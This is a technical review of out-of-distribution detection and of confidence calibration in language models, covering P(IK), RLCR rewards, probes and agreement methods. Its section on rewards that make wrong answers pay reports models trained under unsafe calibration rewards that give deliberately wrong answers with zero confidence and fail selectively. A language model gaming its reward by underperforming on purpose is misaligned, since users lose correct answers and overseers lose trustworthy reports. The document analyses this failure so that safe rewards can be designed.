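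A whole network has more freedom than a last layer, so two large networks can agree on every possible in-distribution picture and still disagree about other pictures. More in-distribution data therefore needn't remove all useful disagreement. But there is little sign that this makes disagreement a good score, since Xia and Bouganis found it worse than a single network's entropy. Averaging the ensemble members' confidence can still help, but the average is still a measure of label uncertainty.

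The leave-out ensemble comes closer to learning the right distinction because each member learns to separate its own classes from the left-out ones. But its failure on noise shows that it still depends on which classes were left out.

Li and colleagues apply their criticism to outlier training too, because the network still has only ID classes as possible answers. This seems too harsh, since the ideal confidence in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula includes q(x), the probability that x is ID rather than a training outlier. The real weaknesses are that label uncertainty also affects the score, as with the coins, and that the test outliers may differ from the training ones. Training against worst-case changes doesn't remove the second weakness, because it protects only a small region around each training outlier.

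Adding an "unknown" class removes the coin problem, but detection still depends on which outliers the network is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It detected bottles and cans as unknown, which are similar to cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier training can also reduce accuracy on familiar classes, which detection tests don't measure. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, Outlier Exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in corrupted or differently sourced pictures. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell, though this isn't inevitable. On ordinary pictures, Bitterwolf and colleagues' networks lost 0.1 points with OpenImages and gained 0.9 with 80 Million Tiny Images. The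 researchers didn't test accuracy on corrupted pictures.

As Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2017, post-hoc scores can't recover information that the features lack. But the "wrong quantity" argument doesn't apply equally well to every post-hoc score. Energy can be high when the logits are large and evenly matched, so it doesn't simply measure label uncertainty. Larger pre-trained networks also keep more information that the classification task doesn't need. In Li and colleagues' tests on new ImageNet classes, MSP's FPR95 was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 network. That is a large improvement, but the detector still accepts more than half of the outliers.

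### A restricted range of inputs

A defender of these detectors can accept that they measure the wrong quantity and still argue that it is close enough to the right one for the inputs a system will actually meet. A camera above a conveyor belt, for example, might see damaged parts, dropped tools and the occasional hand, but not every possible picture. Doctors rely on a similar link when they use a thermometer to check for infection, because fever and infection often occur together.

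Fang and colleagues consider a bounded input space with a finite number of possible ID distributions. They prove that detection is learnable in this setting exactly when, for each ID distribution, one rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest error both on ID inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany them. Restricting the possible outliers makes such a rule more likely to exist.

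Training outliers also needn't match those encountered in use. In the example with normal distributions, the network trained on outliers centred at −2 and +2 would detect outliers centred at +5 with an AUROC of 99.96%, although its training data contained almost nothing there. The nearby outliers force the boundary close to the ID data on both sides, so everything further out falls beyond it. In real networks, training on photographs from OpenImages similarly cut FPR95 on smooth random patterns from 65.8% to zero.

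Pictures, however, can differ from the training data in far more ways than points on a line can. The small improvement from OpenImages on CIFAR-100 suggests that even millions of varied photographs can leave gaps close to the ID classes. The reply is therefore convincing for far-OOD inputs and for deployments with a narrow range of unexpected inputs. It is much weaker for a self-driving car, which Li and colleagues cite as a system whose unfamiliar inputs differ each time.

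A test over time would help decide between the two views. The park could record every unlisted animal and object for two years, train on those from the first year, and test on kinds that first appeared in the second. The test should compare outlier training with post-hoc scores tuned on the same first-year pictures. If outlier training keeps its advantage on new kinds that look unlike the old ones, nearby outliers do shape the boundary for many others. If the advantage shrinks as the resemblance falls, the network has mainly learned to recognise the outliers it was trained on.

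Li and colleagues' oracle could then show why. Researchers could fit one oracle to the ordinary network's features and another to the outlier-trained network's features, using labelled examples of the second-year kinds. If the second oracle does better, outlier training has produced features that help with inputs the network has never seen. If both oracles do equally well but the outlier-trained network's own score is better than the ordinary network's, training has only improved the use of information already in the features, and a better post-hoc score might achieve the same.

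## Whether trained confidence carries over in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has no fixed list of classes. It computes a softmax probability for every possible next token, but this isn't the probability that its answer is right. If a model divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and "President Washington", each wording gets a low probability even though all three are correct.

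For a language model, an unfamiliar input may be a new topic, a new kind of task or a new format. Users usually want to know whether the answer is right, and rarely want to reject a question just because it is unfamiliar, since the model may still answer it correctly. AUROC here therefore measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, rather than ID inputs from OOD ones. The main question is whether confidence trained on one set of tasks still predicts correctness on another.

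### An added output that predicts success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave language models an extra output, much like DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch. This output uses the question alone to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer.

To obtain labels, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 30 times with random sampling. If 20 answers were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and ten labelled "I don't know". If the model gives "I know" a probability of q, its total cross-entropy loss on these copies is −20 log q − 10 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 2/3, the model's success rate on the question. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output.

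Unlike the confidence branch and ConfidNet, this output has plenty of mistakes to learn from, because a language model gets many trivia questions wrong.

The table gives results for a model with 52 billion parameters. Each cell shows AUROC in percent, then the Brier score (lower is better). The Brier score here compares the confidence with 1 if the model usually answers the question correctly and with 0 otherwise.

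| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and code |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4 / 0.151 | 87.3 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 / 0.194 | 98.7 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing words in stories) | 60.6 / 0.431 | 85.3 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 / 0.164 | 88.1 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 62.4 / 0.200 | 75.2 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as when training also included arithmetic. On new tasks, its values were poorly calibrated and mostly too low. On LAMBADA, they were low for nearly every question and also ranked the questions poorly.

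GSM8K is new to both versions of the model, so it is the fairest test of whether varied training helps. Varied training raised AUROC on GSM8K by 13 points, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. In Outlier Exposure, too, the variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question looks rather than what the model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. On questions that only the first model got right, the average P(IK) was 46.3% for the first and 40.9% for the second. On questions that only the second got right, the averages were 40.8% and 47.7%. P(IK) therefore reflects what each model knows, but only slightly.

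The extra output can also use information in the prompt, an ability with no obvious counterpart in the image methods. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer, even though the output was trained only on questions without articles.

### A reward for accurate confidence

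In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a model to write its confidence after its answer. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states.

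Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses this reward:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the expected error is smallest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

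| Stated confidence | Error if right | Error if wrong | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and z, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating a confidence of 1, so it would do best by claiming certainty.

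The reward also has to favour correct answers. When q equals p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09, so a model never gains by choosing the answer less likely to be correct.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Without the first z in the formula, a model does best by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, which makes the squared error zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect. Deep Gamblers had a similar problem when its networks learned to abstain on every image.

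Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty can cause the same failure. The expected reward for an answer with accurate confidence p is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.30 when p is 0.2, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model is given up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty chose no option almost every time, while the RLCR model was right 34.4% of the time. But the logarithmic penalty did not cause this failure on a realistic question-answering task.

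Even the squared error is safe only if its weight isn't too large. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the limit is 1, the weight RLCR uses. With a weight of 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which has a reward of 0. They report that models trained with unsafe rewards learn to fail selectively on practical datasets. A designer therefore can't improve calibration simply by increasing the penalty.

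A safe reward may still be hard to optimise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and they separate the two objectives. Their claim is compatible with the derivation above, which identifies the best outcome but doesn't show that training will reach it. Separation doesn't always help, however. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained only its confidence and the analysis before it, AUROC on new tasks was 57%, compared with 68% for joint training.

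### RLCR on trained and untrained tasks

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs, and answering it requires facts from two of them. The researchers removed one or both of those two paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. All figures are percentages, and ECE is the expected calibration error.

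| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7 / 54 / 53 | 53.3 / 54 / 40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0 / 50 / 37 | 53.9 / 50 / 46 |
| The same, scored by a separate classifier | 63.0 / 66 / 7 | 53.9 / 58 / 24 |
| The same, scored by a linear probe | 63.0 / 55 / 10 | 53.9 / 53 / 38 |
| The same, scored by answer probability | 63.0 / 72 / 36 | 53.9 / 60 / 42 |
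| RLCR | 62.1 / 69 / 3 | 56.2 / 68 / 21 |

The model trained only for correctness outputs close to full confidence almost every time, so its AUROC is at chance. RLCR ranks answers about equally well on old and new tasks, but its calibration error rises from 3% to 21%.

RLCR's ranking also holds up better than that of the separate classifier, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model. This differs from the results for images, where the jointly trained confidence branch was unreliable, possibly because an RLCR model writes an analysis of what could be wrong before it states its confidence. Without this analysis, calibration error on new tasks rises from 21% to 26%. That is still far below the 46% for correctness-only training, so the analysis explains only a small part of the improvement.

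Answer probability, the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, needs no confidence training, yet it has the highest AUROC on HotpotQA. It also ranks answers better than RLCR on two maths sets (79% against 72% on MATH-500, and 78% against 74% on GSM8K). But it is at or below chance on the two trivia sets, where RLCR scores 73% and 60%. Because answer probability is applied to the correctness-only model's answers, these results compare models as well as confidence scores.

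The averages also hide large calibration errors on individual datasets. RLCR answers 91% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but has a calibration error of 30%. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because so few of its answers are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it answers only 12% correctly and has a calibration error of 34%, which must be mostly overconfidence.

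How well confidence carries over also depends on the training data. After training on maths, RLCR's AUROC on non-maths tasks was 60%, only slightly better than the 55% and 57% of two separate classifiers. Perhaps confidence trained on HotpotQA carries over better because the dataset's missing paragraphs give the model practice at noticing that it lacks information.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

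In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated RLCR on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with less encouraging results. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. On a harder maths test, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They trace this to the model's behavior before training, when it stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. In their analysis, the gradient for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it.

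Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model states either 0.95 or 0.30. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the gradient towards that value is about 0.004. If it states each value half the time, the gradient is about 0.106, roughly 25 times as large. The reward is highest at 0.30 in both cases, but a model that almost never states 0.30 learns this very slowly.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3, so the targets average 0.6 across all the answers. They then train on equal numbers of answers for every target value, so that the model learns to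 state low confidence as well as high. The model learns confidence from all the answers but imitates the reasoning only in correct ones. They report that this improved both calibration and ranking for five reward methods across 16 benchmarks.

### Probes under increasing shift

A probe is a small network that reads a trained language model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. Like ConfidNet, it leaves the original model unchanged. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data.

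They compared the probes with sequence probability, the probability of the whole generated answer. Papers often call this MSP, but it is not the maximum softmax probability. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for Llama-3.1-8B. This ratio is 1 if a score ranks the answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it ranks them at random.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
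|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mix of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats sequence probability only when it is trained on the same dataset it is tested on. Only one probing method beat sequence probability under any shift (0.59 against 0.57), and that method itself uses sequence probability. On long answers, sequence probability is no better than chance (−0.01), and the probes do little better once the data changes.

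The choice of layer makes a modest difference on familiar data but a large one on other tasks. Researchers who test only on familiar data could easily choose the last layer without noticing that it transfers poorly.

Stacey and colleagues also found that new probes trained on each dataset separately still worked. The activations therefore contain the necessary information, but how it relates to correctness changes from one dataset to another. Li and colleagues' oracle distinguishes inadequate features from a failing score for images, and here the score fails even though the features are good enough.

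The size of the failure depends partly on how one measures correctness. The table uses an automatic measure of factual consistency. When another language model judged correctness instead, the middle-layer probe scored 0.68 on short answers from its own dataset and still reached 0.45 in the most distant setting. The experiments used fairly small models and 1,800 training examples per probe, although up to four times as many examples gave similar results.

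Smaller studies suggest that the size of the shift matters. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a fixed probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models when only the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent transfer between factual recall, logic and maths.

OOD detection can help with this problem. Stacey and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a question's features lie from the probe's training data, and shift weight from the probe to sequence probability as the distance grows. On short answers, this hybrid scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 on different tasks, keeping the probe's advantage where it had one. It can't help much with long answers, where sequence probability is also no better than chance.

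### Agreement between samples

Another untrained method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are "Paris", the confidence is 0.8. This resembles an ensemble, but it samples one model repeatedly, and it requires ten generations instead of one.

Confidence estimates based on agreement can stay better calibrated than token probabilities when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for an agreement-based method when the language of maths problems changes, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But a variant that combined agreement with token probabilities did worse than token probabilities alone when moved between maths datasets.

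A model's answers can agree and still be wrong if it repeats the same mistake, just as ensemble members can all mistake a letter I for a 1. Its answers can also differ when all of them are right. Kadavath and colleagues found that the variety of a model's answers became a worse guide to correctness on programming problems as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

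Training can also directly target agreement among a model's answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when its correct answers agree and its wrong ones differ. Its largest reported gains over models trained to state their confidence are a 45% lower calibration error and a 23% higher AUROC.

### Why calibration fails when ranking survives

In several of these experiments, the ranking carried over to new tasks better than the confidence values did. This may be because the model's accuracy differs between tasks. *Shared Doubt* (2026) moved a probe from one language to another and found that calibration carried over best when the model was about equally accurate in both.

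Suppose a model gets 80% of its training questions right, so the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. If an answer has features that are four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the odds rise to 16 to 1 and the confidence should be 94%. On a new task where the model is right only 30% of the time, the same features give odds of 12 to 7, or 63%. If the confidence output is still 94%, it is badly overconfident, even though it ranks the answers exactly as before.

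This also makes thresholds hard to reuse. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system with a threshold chosen on one multiple-choice test answered 28.8% of the questions on another, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was chosen on the second test itself. When a threshold chosen on one set of open-ended questions was used on another, the system answered none.

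A language model's threshold depends on how often the model is right on the new task, so someone has to check a sample of its answers there. An image detector's threshold needs only ID pictures, which the user already has. The checked sample lets the user correct confidence values that are consistently too high or too low. Adjusting the values won't help if confidence also no longer separates right answers from wrong ones reliably, as happened with most probes on distant tasks.
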